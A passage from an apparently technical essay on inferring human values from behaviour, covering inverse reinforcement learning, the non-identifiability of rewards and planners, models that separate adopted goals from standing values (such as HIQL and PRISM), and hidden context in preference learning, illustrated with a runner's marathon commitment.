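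The choice rule does remain reliable under some errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that it is much more robust than the assumption that people always choose the best option. But none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. A learner could easily be wrong about where Lena's actions lead if its model left out the fact that each month of training leaves her with less to do.

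In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much harm a wrong model can do by simulating people whose true rewards they knew. They gave these people various biases, such as optimism or short-sightedness, and had a learner infer the rewards from their behaviour. A learner that treated a bias as random noise could end up further from the truth than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

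Watching the walkers can also make the learner less accurate. Suppose it starts by giving equal chances to A being worth 3 more than B, B being worth 3 more than A, and the two being equal. It then sees seven people out of ten carry on to A. A and B are in fact equal, but under the choice rule, the chance the learner gives to this falls from 1 in 3 to about 1 in 9,300.

### What one person's route can show

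Suppose the learner watches only one walker, Omar, who sets off for A, meets the gust and carries on. All four explanations of Lena's refusal fit him too. He may always have preferred A, he may be filtering, he may have a goal bonus, or he may have developed a lasting fondness for A on the way. A lasting fondness is less plausible after a short walk than after three months of training.

If each of these explanations gives Omar a 70% chance of carrying on, then seeing him do it doesn't change how likely they are relative to each other. It does count against the idea that he likes both places equally and is following the ordinary choice rule, which gives him only a 12% chance of carrying on. But 12% isn't low enough for a single walk to rule this idea out.

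Omar's first move doesn't help much. Someone who preferred A would probably have headed for it, but someone who preferred B would have headed there and might then have carried on to B after a gust. So setting off for one of them doesn't show that he had a favourite.

A single action can even fit values that are exact opposites in that situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand and sends the money to whoever has the better cards. She may have called because she wants to win the money and judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may have called because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judged from his confidence that he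 is ahead.

### Why more behaviour is not enough

It seems natural to keep watching Alice until her aims become clear. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of watching is enough. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the person's rewards into actions, including any biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ stands for what the person would do in every possible situation, then

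$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume the learner knows $\pi$ perfectly, so it isn't short of data. It still can't recover $R$, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$, so it generates Omar's behaviour whether he loves A, hates A or doesn't care about it.

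Some strange descriptions therefore fit Omar as well as any sensible one. He might want nothing and act as he does anyway. He might want to do exactly what he does in each situation, which would make him perfectly rational. Or he might want to avoid doing those things and always choose what is worst for him. Reversing both the reward function and the planner never changes the behaviour, much as multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. A similarly strange description fits the walkers if the learner can also choose $\beta$. It can fit both the fresh starts and the gust exactly by making A and B equal and setting $\beta$ to about −0.42. That describes people who tend to choose whichever place is worse for them.

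Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple theories, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the strange ones here. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any description that generates Omar's behaviour has to contain enough information to do so, and "he does this whatever he wants" adds almost nothing to that. A sensible description adds a lot, because it has to specify how biased he is and when. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

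The claim that sensible descriptions are complicated is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined "sensible". But the argument about reversal doesn't depend on it, because the exact opposite of a sensible description is about as simple as the description itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever a learner decides to do for someone, under some reward function it can't rule out, it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

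Each explanation of Lena's refusal can also be written as a pair of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. If she preferred running all along, $R$ favours running and $p$ is the ordinary choice rule. If she is filtering, $R$ is the same as in January, but $p$ skips most comparisons. If the goal adds a bonus, $R$ depends on whether she has the goal. If her standing values changed, $R$ depends on the date. A learner that allows only a fixed $R$ and the ordinary choice rule has assumed the first explanation before seeing any data.

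### What added assumptions and data can do

People face the same problem when working out what somebody wants, yet they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable aim or a mistake. A learner also needs some normative assumptions.

One possible assumption, which the essay's author considers in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, is that anything people do may be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. A learner that assumed this would give more weight to Lena's statement in January that she was torn than to her refusal in April. The commenter whose proposal prompted the idea objected that they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go. The assumption still seems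 a better starting point than assuming that everything people do shows what they want.

A learner can also make assumptions about how people plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people look ahead a limited distance that varies with the situation. In a road-crossing game with 52 players, its model predicted about 65% of actions correctly, compared with 55% for a standard method. In a driving game with 47 players, it predicted 72%, compared with 63%. But the model's inferred rewards were consistent with those of the standard method, so the improvement seems to have come from a better account of planning. The strange descriptions of Omar also predict him perfectly, so good predictions don't show that the inferred rewards are right.

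Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that a learner who knows someone's choice rule can infer their rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two sufficiently different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains however many environments the learner sees, because the learner doesn't know the choice rule either.

Another approach is to learn the planner first, from tasks with known rewards. For example, a learner could estimate each player's persistence bias from the fishing game and correct for it in other tasks. This assumes that players cared only about the money, and that their bias is equally strong when they pursue other goals, such as a marathon. According to Skalse and Abate, when Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps, they ran into significant practical difficulties.

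An observer might also look inside the person. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could inspect the code to check whether she calls when her cards look good or when Bob looks confident. But the observer would have to know what the parts of the program represent, and would likewise have to know what brain activity represents, such as the vmPFC signal in the fishing game.

The way a person acts may change even if their values never do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that earlier methods for dealing with human error assume that people act in the same way throughout. They study people who are still learning, and prove that if a value learner knows only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can work out which action is best for them, but not how much better it is. This is a serious limitation for an assistant that needs to know how much better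 A is than B to decide whether A is worth two extra steps.

### Four tests

If the learner can assume that people follow the ordinary choice rule when they have no goal, it can use different kinds of choice to tell the explanations apart. The table shows the percentage of people who would choose A in each test if 70% carried on after the original gust. In the filtering row, about two-thirds of people carry on without comparing A and B, but everyone notices and reconsiders if A itself gets worse. In the last row, the trip has permanently made A worth 2.85 more. The middle two tests take place just after the gust.

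| Explanation | Fresh choice with no goal held | Better alternative: B is worth 3 more | Devalued goal: A is worth 3 less | Fresh choice long after the goal ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred A all along | 94.5% | 10% | 10% | 94.5% |
| Filtering | 50% | 66% | 1% | 50% |
| Goal bonus | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Changed standing values | 50% | 10% | 10% | 94.5% |

A fresh choice before the trip shows who preferred A all along. If someone had no preference then but favours A long afterwards, their standing values seem to have changed. Filtering and a goal bonus give the same results before the trip and long afterwards, so only the two middle tests can distinguish them.

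Real results will fit the rows less neatly. The players in the fishing game came closest to the filtering row, but they still responded to better alternatives. They may also have had a goal bonus, and a mixture of the two would give figures between the rows.

Lena's case would be harder to test. The learner may not have observed her before she entered the race, and her memory of January is weaker evidence than a choice she made at the time. By November, her fitness and her friends at the running club could also lead her to enter another marathon, even if she valued running as she did before.

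Someone could also reject the tests' assumption that the choices a person makes without the goal are the ones to trust. A person who has resolved to stop drinking may distrust the choices they make without that resolution. The learner should then give more weight to what the person does while committed, but it couldn't work this out from the tests' percentages alone, because they would be the same either way.

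### Dismissing commitment as noise or bias

A learner makes the opposite mistake if it correctly assumes that A and B are equally good but treats every departure from the shorter route as noise. It can lower $\beta$ to model the walkers as less reliable, but even at $\beta = 0$ it predicts that only 50% will carry on to A. With $\beta = 0$, it can't learn anything about what people value, because every reward function predicts the same 50/50 split. It would also predict that half of them would carry on if A were 20 steps farther away than B. The game with two dots showed that people aren't that indifferent to distance.

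Treating persistence as a systematic bias fits the 70% better, but it can lead an assistant to interfere more. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent gains by overriding a person's choices when it models that person as irrational and tries to maximise their rewards. An assistant that treated persistence as a bias would therefore keep steering the walkers to B and count the two steps saved each time as a benefit.

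The assistant may be wrong about the benefit. Suppose Omar has told a friend to meet him at A, and letting her down would reduce the value to him of going to B from 6 to 3. Going to A is still worth 4, so he is right to carry on. The assistant has mistaken a good reason for a bias because its model doesn't include the friend.

Persistence can help people coordinate even without an explicit arrangement. In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), simulated agents could choose a target and stop replanning for a while. This made them predictable, so others could coordinate with them. When the reward for cooperating was low, agents did best by planning at the start and then keeping their target, because they didn't abandon opportunities that were barely worth pursuing. This result is about groups, so it doesn't show that persistence helps Omar when he is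 walking alone.

Sometimes people do persist by mistake. Most players in the fishing game would probably have earned more with some advice to switch. That is easy to judge because the game's rules set the value of a full net. No rule sets how much Lena should value finishing a marathon, so an assistant should be more cautious about correcting her.

A learner that discards persistence as error also loses information. Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the right model of someone's bias can infer more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In their driving example, a rational driver makes the same manoeuvre whether or not she cares a lot about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she cares about speed, but merges and stays in lane if she doesn't, so the learner can infer her preference from her mistake.

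Omar's persistence could be informative in the same way. If he keeps heading for A when it is 2 steps farther away than B but gives up when it is 5 steps farther, the learner can estimate how much reaching A matters to him while he has that goal. If he always switched to the nearer place, the learner would find out only that he dislikes walking. The learner may not need a very exact model to benefit. In the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that treated the bias as noise. This is encouraging for models that try to represent goals separately from standing values.

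## Models that separate adopted goals from standing values

A learner could avoid many of these mistakes by separately estimating what the people walking to A or B care about in general and what they are trying to do at the moment. Several kinds of model allow a person or animal to change goals partway through, and they are fairly good at detecting when that happens. They are much worse at inferring why someone adopted a goal, or whether adopting it changed anything they valued.

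### A two-level model

A simple model has standing values on one level and an adopted goal on the other. Let $w_g$ be what reaching place $g$ is worth to someone by their standing values, which is 10 for both A and B. Let $u_t(g)$ be that worth minus the cost of the steps still to go at time $t$. If both places are 5 steps away at the start, $u_0$ is 5 for each. People adopt a goal by the usual choice rule, applied to destinations instead of single actions:

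$$P(\text{adopt } g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u_0(g))}{\sum_{g'} \exp(\beta\, u_0(g'))}$$

Half of them therefore adopt A. Then something happens, such as the gust of wind, and they either keep their goal or change it:

$$P(\text{keep } g) = \rho + (1-\rho)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,[u_t(g)+b])}{\exp(\beta\,[u_t(g)+b]) + \sum_{g' \neq g} \exp(\beta\, u_t(g'))}$$

The number $\rho$ is the chance that they don't reconsider, so it measures filtering. If they do reconsider, they apply the choice rule again, but the goal they already hold gets a goal bonus of $b$. When $\rho$ and $b$ are both 0, having a goal makes no difference. The goal ends when they reach it or decide it is impossible. The bonus then disappears, but $w$ remains.

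What people do at each step depends on both levels:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_{w,g}(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_{w,g}(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_{w,g}(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect from taking action $a$ and then continuing to $g$. Suppose Omar walks to A by a long dry path instead of crossing a muddy field. His goal explains why he is heading for A, and his dislike of mud, which he would also have on the way to B, explains the detour. So a learner can infer someone's standing values from how they pursue a goal. If Lena does all her long runs in the woods and never uses a treadmill, she probably likes being outdoors, whether or not she likes running.

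So far $w$ is fixed. To let a goal change standing values, we can add an amount $\delta$ to $w_g$ once someone has started pursuing $g$, and leave it there after the goal ends. Each of the four explanations for why 70% of people carry on to A is then a different setting of the same model:

| Explanation | $w_A - w_B$ at the start | $\rho$ | $b$ | $\delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred A all along | 2.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
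| Filtering | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal bonus | 0 | 0 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Changed standing values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.85 |

### When a bonus and a filter make different predictions

The gust gives B a lead of 2. Adding a bonus of 2.85 to A puts A ahead by 0.85, and 70% of people carry on with it. With filtering instead, 66% carry on without thinking about it. About one in eight of the other 34% also choose A, which adds 4 percentage points and again makes the total 70%.

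Suppose a free concert starts at B and raises B's value by 4, so that B leads by 6. The bonus no longer makes up the difference, so only about 4% of people carry on to A. If people are filtering instead, about 66% still carry on, because they never consider the concert.

| B's lead | No effect of the goal | Goal bonus of 2.85 | 66% don't reconsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 83% |
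| 2 | 12% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 2% | 24% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 4% | 66% |

With a lead of 6, a learner wouldn't need to watch many people. Carrying on is about 16 times as likely under filtering as under the bonus, so seeing one person carry on would raise the probability of filtering from even odds to 94%. Seeing one person switch favours the bonus by a factor of only about 2.8, because a third of the people who filter would switch too.

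People may well do both. A bonus of 1 combined with a 59% chance of not reconsidering also gives a 70% chance of staying at a lead of 2, and a 59% chance at a lead of 6. The learner therefore needs to observe choices at more than one lead. At a very large lead, hardly anyone who reconsiders would stay, so the learner can estimate $\rho$, the chance of not reconsidering, almost directly. It can then estimate the bonus from choices at a smaller lead. These calculations take $\beta$ as known, but the learner also needs fresh starts at unequal distances to estimate it.

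Existing data don't settle the matter. The restaurant game used only one lead, of two steps. If $\beta$ can vary, the dot game's figures (57% at equal distances and 17% at five steps farther) can be fitted exactly either by a bonus worth about three-quarters of a step or by ignoring the new dot 14% of the time.

A very good offer can still catch the attention of someone who is filtering, so $\rho$ may fall as B's lead grows. If it fell from 0.66 at a lead of 2 to about 0.04 at a lead of 6, filtering would predict the same behaviour as the bonus, and observing more leads wouldn't tell the two apart. Making people compare A and B just after the gust would. If only a filter was keeping them on course, 12% would choose A, compared with 70% if they had a bonus.

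### Logical rules for dropping a goal

The idea of modelling persistence separately is much older than these statistical methods. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analysed intention by spelling out when an agent can drop a goal. They wanted principles for designing artificial agents that would also approximate a theory of human action, and they tried to capture the roles that Bratman gave to intentions. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Following the definition in Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Lena has a persistent goal of finishing a marathon if:

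1. she has chosen that she will finish one later;
2. she believes that she hasn't finished one yet; and
3. she won't give up that choice before she believes either that she has finished one or that she never will.

In the two-level model, this means that $\rho$ is 1 until she succeeds or success becomes impossible. No offer of a cello, however good, would stop her. But Cohen and Levesque also allowed for goals that depend on something else, and *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) includes in its summary that a goal can be dropped when it is no longer relevant. If Lena were running to raise money for a hospital, she could give up the race if the hospital closed. To apply this condition, a learner has to know what the goal was for.

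Creel and colleagues try to repair problems that Munindar Singh found in the logic. One is that an agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row. If Lena has just run a lap of the park, she can't have a persistent goal of having just run one, because she would have to believe that she hadn't. Creel and colleagues avoid this by tying each intended action to an expected outcome, so Lena could run the first lap to warm up and the second to build speed. Another problem is that under the theory's assumptions, some very unlikely goals are bound to come true even if the agent never acts on them. To fix this, Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever.

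*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) mentions three strategies that Rao and Georgeff defined in 1991, which differ in how stubbornly an agent keeps a goal. Suppose Lena injures her knee so badly that she can't finish in October. A blindly committed agent would keep the goal until she believed she had achieved it, while a single-minded agent would drop it once she realised it was impossible. An open-minded agent would keep it only while she still wanted to finish. These are rules for designing agents, not findings about people, but a learner could use them as hypotheses about how Lena will respond to bad news.

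*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) infers commitment from behaviour. It scores how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it intends to reach a goal, and treats the agent as committed if the score stays high from some point on and drops only when the agent believes the goal is achieved or no longer feasible. This could help check whether someone is sticking to a goal, but a person who had always preferred A would score just as high as one who picked A arbitrarily and then committed to it.

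### Inferring a goal that stays fixed

Bayesian inverse planning starts with a probability for each goal that someone might have and updates it after each action. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use a version that also tracks what the person believes. Without the beliefs, it is

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, g)$$

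The first term on the right is the probability of the goal before seeing any actions. Each other term is the probability that a person with that goal takes a particular action, calculated using the choice rule with the cost of the remaining route in place of reward.

Suppose that Omar can step only towards A or towards B, and that $\beta = 1$. A step the wrong way lowers his utility by 2, because he has to walk back. He is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to step towards A when A is his goal as when B is. If the learner starts at 50%, its probability that he is going to A rises to 88% after one step towards A and 98% after two.

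People seem to reason in a similar way. Ying and colleagues had 206 people play a treasure hunt in which they could pay to watch another player, whose goal they didn't know, to find out where useful objects were. A model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the cost of watching made predictions that had a correlation of 0.83 with how long people watched. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to people who plan badly. Its method can infer a goal from actions that fail and steps that have to be retraced, so it need not treat a mistake as a change of goal.

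In Ying and colleagues' model, the other player's goal stays fixed, which amounts to setting $\rho$ to 1. Applied to the walkers, it would have to treat the 30% who turn towards B after the gust as having wanted B from the start or as making a mistake. It also takes the starting probabilities as given. The two-level model derives them from the adoption equation, so the goals people adopt are evidence about their standing values. If Omar sets off for A on nine mornings out of ten when both places are equally far away, A is probably worth about 2.2 more to him than B.

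Reinforcement learning can represent something like a temporary goal as an option, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a way of behaving while it is active, and a rule for when it stops. Omar's option of walking to A might start anywhere in town and stop when he gets there. An agent that always lets its options run to the end is filtering perfectly. Sutton and colleagues also proved that an agent does at least as well if it abandons an option whenever switching has a higher value. The proof doesn't account for the effort of checking whether switching is better, so persistence may still be useful.

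Some methods discover options by dividing demonstrations into reusable skills. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* that these methods recover ways of behaving rather than reward functions. They could learn how Omar gets to A without learning what A is worth to him.

### Reward functions that switch

Multi-intention IRL tries to recover several reward functions from the same data. An "intention" here is the reward function the agent is currently following, so it doesn't have to involve a plan or resistance to reconsidering.

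Some methods assign a single intention to each demonstration. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) presents one that infers the number of reward functions from the data. Its neural network has one part that all the intentions share and a separate part for each. The shared part only picks out features of a situation, and the separate parts determine how rewarding those features are, so the shared part only slightly resembles standing values. The method would also have to use one reward function to explain the whole walk of someone who sets off for A and then turns back to B.

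Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, allow switches within a demonstration. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), assumes $K$ reward functions and a table of switching probabilities:

$$P(z_{t+1} = j \mid z_t = i) = \Lambda_{ij}$$

Here $z_t$ is the intention at time $t$, and $\Lambda_{ii}$ is the chance of keeping intention $i$ for another step. The intentions form a Markov chain. HIQL first estimates how likely each intention is to have produced each action. It then runs IRL separately for each intention, relying mostly on the actions that intention probably produced. It repeats both steps.

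Zhu and colleagues applied HIQL to data from mice that had spent seven hours exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. For ten mice with restricted access to water, a model with two intentions gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. The researchers named the intention that led straight to the water "thirsty" and the one that led back to the entrance "tired". The mice usually started with the thirsty intention, and they were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than back. For mice with free access to water, the researchers found an "exploring" intention in place of the thirsty one.

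HIQL predicted the mice's movements better than dynamic IRL, an earlier method in which rewards change gradually. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that animals switch intentions in steps. But HIQL also did better in a simulated test where both methods had only one intention, so some of its advantage doesn't come from switching.

In HIQL, the chance of switching doesn't depend on what the alternative is worth, which is a serious limitation for studying goal persistence. If it learned from the walkers that 70% of people keep going to A after the gust, it would still predict 70% if there were a concert at B. In effect, it assumes something like filtering and can't detect a goal bonus.

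The Markov chain also has no memory. A mouse that has just started drinking and one that has drunk its fill may both have the thirsty intention, and HIQL gives them the same chance of switching. A method called SWIRL adds recent locations to the state, but with 127 locations, tracking just two at a time produces 16,129 combinations. In May 2026, Sheng and colleagues introduced PRISM, which replaces the chain with a small recurrent neural network. The network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far and gives a probability for each intention at each step.

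PRISM was first tested on a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. The agent heads for a goal in a small grid, and each time it meets a barrier, its chance of switching between pursuing the goal and giving up rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. PRISM isn't given the barrier count, but its estimates followed the growing frustration. It recovered the values behind giving up better than HIQL did, with an average error of 5.60 compared with 6.12. For the values behind pursuing the goal, PRISM's error was 2.40, and a method with only one reward function did slightly better, at 2.06. The extra intention mainly helped explain behaviour that a single reward function missed.

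With the labyrinth data, PRISM found intentions to seek water, return home and explore. Its score on held-out data corresponds to a probability of about 52% for each move a mouse made, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 42% for PRISM with a single intention. The third dataset, BridgeData V2, contains recordings of people controlling a robot arm. Without labels, PRISM divided these into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The probability corresponding to its score rose from 8% with one intention to 31% with four.

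There is some reason to discount these scores, because the network's input at each step includes the action taken then. The scores may therefore partly reflect how well PRISM explains a move in hindsight. Adding more intentions also kept improving the fit to the robot data, which reached 44% with six, but the researchers reported four because further ones became hard to interpret. For the mouse data, they penalised PRISM for switching intentions too often, so some of the persistence it found comes from that penalty.

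The robot results also suggest that PRISM may be detecting steps in a plan rather than the adopted goal behind them. Someone moving a spoon into a pot has the same goal while approaching the spoon, grasping it and carrying it. Given a year of data on Lena, PRISM might find intentions to warm up, run and stretch, but none to finish a marathon. It would also need the whole year's data before it started, so it is better suited to studying her training afterwards than to assisting her in April.

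### Finding the fewest changes

Another approach is to let the reward function change at any time but look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Without some such restriction, the problem has far too many answers. If $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, then any reward of the form

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu_{t+1}(s')$$

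explains their behaviour perfectly. The numbers $\nu_t(s)$ can be anything, as long as they are zero at the end, because they only move reward between earlier and later steps.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that is guaranteed to find an explanation with the fewest reward changes if given the exact values of these probabilities. It works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one fixed reward function can explain it, then marks a change and starts a new period.

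The algorithm tends to miss changes when it has limited observations. Shehab and colleagues simulated agents moving around a 25-square grid for 50 steps, during which the reward changed five times. The algorithm found about one change on average from 200,000 runs and 3.5 from a million, and it needed 8 million to find all five every time. The reward also changed at the same five steps in every run. Lena provides only one run, and other people don't drop their goals on the same day as she does.

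Preferring fewer changes is reasonable when the data are weak, but it means that if one reward function can account for everything Lena does from January to October, the algorithm won't split that function into a love of running and a temporary bonus. If she is still running the following spring, the algorithm can't distinguish a change in her values from a goal she has just kept for longer.

### What the methods leave out

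Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly and found that Lena's behaviour followed a reward function for running from January until October. That result still wouldn't show whether she entered the race because she loved running, because her coach pushed her into it, or because she had to pick something. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates "what happened" from "why it happened" by first grouping similar behaviour and then recovering a reward function for each group. But "why" here means only the reward that would produce the behaviour, not how someone came to pursue that reward.

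The methods also can't determine whether people endorse their goals. They do no better than a single preference ordering with an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. HIQL could assign one reward function to seeking the drug and another to avoiding it, and it would probably predict his behavior well, but both reward functions would have the same status in the model.

HIQL and PRISM also can't easily represent a change in standing values, because they estimate each reward function once, from all the data together. If Lena has an "ordinary life" intention before and after the marathon, it must have the same reward function both times. If she has come to love running, the model can only add another intention or treat the marathon goal as if it had never ended. The two-level model represents such a change with a separate term, $\delta$, but doesn't make $\delta$ any easier to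 measure.

### Data and questions that would help

To learn why people adopt goals, researchers need to watch them choose some. In most experiments, the experimenter sets the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* instead compares people with language models in a potion-making game where players choose their own goals. The 175 human players repeatedly chose which of six potions to try to make. They earned nothing extra for learning more recipes, but they still explored, in ways that varied from person to person. A learner that applied the adoption equation literally would infer that each new potion was worth more to them than the last, when they may just have been curious. The equation therefore needs further terms for curiosity and pressure from other people.

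Assigning goals by coin toss could remove most of the uncertainty about why someone adopted a goal. Researchers could recruit people who are torn between two hobbies, such as running and the cello, and willing to let a coin decide. The two groups should start with similar standing values, so any later difference would come from the goal and what followed from it. The researchers could then give both groups the same tests as the walkers. They could improve the other hobby by different amounts during the year, then offer everyone a fresh choice a year after the goal ended.

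An assistant can't toss a coin for Lena, but it can ask her questions, though few systems seem to ask the right ones. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and found that they almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. They propose letting people mark an intention as provisional, which would give direct evidence about $\rho$ in the two-level model. They also found that systems rarely track whether the user or the system shaped an intention. If an assistant suggested the marathon, it should be slower to conclude from Lena's agreement that she loves running.

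The assistant should ask most of these questions in January, because asking Lena in April whether she would still choose the marathon makes her reconsider it. If she is filtering, the question could end the filtering it was meant to measure. When she enters the race, the assistant could ask what she wants from it, what would make her give it up, and how good another offer would have to be for her to want to hear about it. To find out whether she endorses the goal, it could ask whether she would be glad or sorry to lose her interest in running.

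Lena may not know the answers, or may give ones that make her sound more determined than she is. But an assistant can check her answers against what she does later. If she says she is running mainly for the company but keeps training alone after her friends leave the club, the assistant should doubt that explanation and ask her again.

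## What preference comparisons reveal about commitments

An assistant that works with Lena for a year can ask her what she wants from the marathon. A preference model usually learns without such answers. Its training data consists of many pairwise comparisons, and developers seldom know what people were trying to achieve when they made each comparison.

### Pooling answers from before and after

Suppose a group of people compare two plans for the spring, one built around running and one around the cello. Before any of them has a goal, they choose the running plan 50% of the time. After they all enter a marathon, they choose the running plan 90% of the time. A single model trained on equal numbers of comparisons from the two periods will predict 70%, which is off by 20 percentage points in each.

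In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% probability of choosing the running plan means that it scores 0.85 more than the cello plan. The actual gap was 0 before people adopted the goal and 2.2 afterward, so 0.85 matches neither gap nor their average of 1.1. The result also depends on who answers. If the comparisons came from a running app, where perhaps nine in ten answers are from people already in training, the model would predict 86%.

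Acting on the model makes things worse, because a system that always suggests the higher-scoring plan will suggest running to everyone, including people with no goal, half of whom would have chosen the cello.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. In one of their examples, people's preferences depend on the month, but the model ignores the date. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard preference model ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, which is called the Borda count after a voting rule.

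When people hold different goals, ranking by Borda count can put an option first even though most people prefer another. Suppose 60% of comparisons come from people learning the cello, who rank the cello first, a marathon second and a 10-kilometre race last. The other 40% come from marathon runners, who rank the marathon first, the 10-kilometre race second and the cello last. If each group compares every pair equally often, the marathon has the highest Borda count, although the larger group prefers the cello.

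| Option | Against the cello | Against the marathon | Against the shorter race | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cello | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Marathon | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Shorter race | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The cello scores higher than the marathon if the dataset contains only those two. If the developer adds the shorter race, the marathon scores higher than the cello, although nobody's preference between the two has changed.

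Counting how often each response wins also ignores how strongly people prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need the money.

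As a remedy, they propose a model that gives each option a range of possible scores instead of just one. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had instructions to prefer helpful replies and others to prefer harmless ones. The model detected the conflict without being given each rater's instructions. Those instructions were a bit like adopted goals, so the method might also detect that something unrecorded affects how people rate the running plan. It wouldn't show whether the cause was a goal, a difference in taste or poor sleep.

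The ranges also don't show how one person's answers are related. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that such a model averages over the hidden context separately for each option, although the same context affects many of a person's answers. The model could learn that early nights and long runs are each popular with some people, but not that they are popular with the same people. Recording who gave each answer would fix that for most purposes. But Lena is the same person in January and April, so the data would also have to include when she answered.

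*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses another clue, how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of choice, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until they pick one. The larger the difference in value, the faster the evidence tends to build up, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. Response times could help with the Pell Grant problem, but they could mislead a learner when the person has adopted a goal. Someone who is filtering may decline the cello at once because she isn't comparing it with anything, and a learner that assumed drift-diffusion would infer that she greatly prefers running.

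### Choices where neither option is better

So far, the people without a goal could have been indifferent between the plans. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers incommensurable options, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's cases of parity fit this definition. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon from the start. Or they may have found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and then deliberated until they preferred Lisbon. A dataset records the same choice in all three cases.

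Wang argues that choice data rarely distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by turning the small-improvement argument into an experiment. For example, people might choose a cello with a better bow over the same cello with the ordinary bow 95% of the time, and have no preference between the ordinary cello and the marathon.

| Comparison | If the cello and marathon are equal | If they are on a par | Bradley-Terry's best fit to the "on a par" column |
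| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cello chosen over marathon | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Better bow chosen over ordinary bow | 95% | 95% | 79% |
| Cello with better bow chosen over marathon | 95% | 50% | 66% |

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the middle column, because a better bow that raises the cello's score must also make the cello more likely to be chosen over the marathon. A developer who checked the fit would see that something was wrong.

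Those figures can also arise without parity. People who are unsure which option is better might answer the same way, since a better bow wouldn't resolve their doubts. The figures would also look the same if half the group had always strongly preferred the cello and the other half the marathon.

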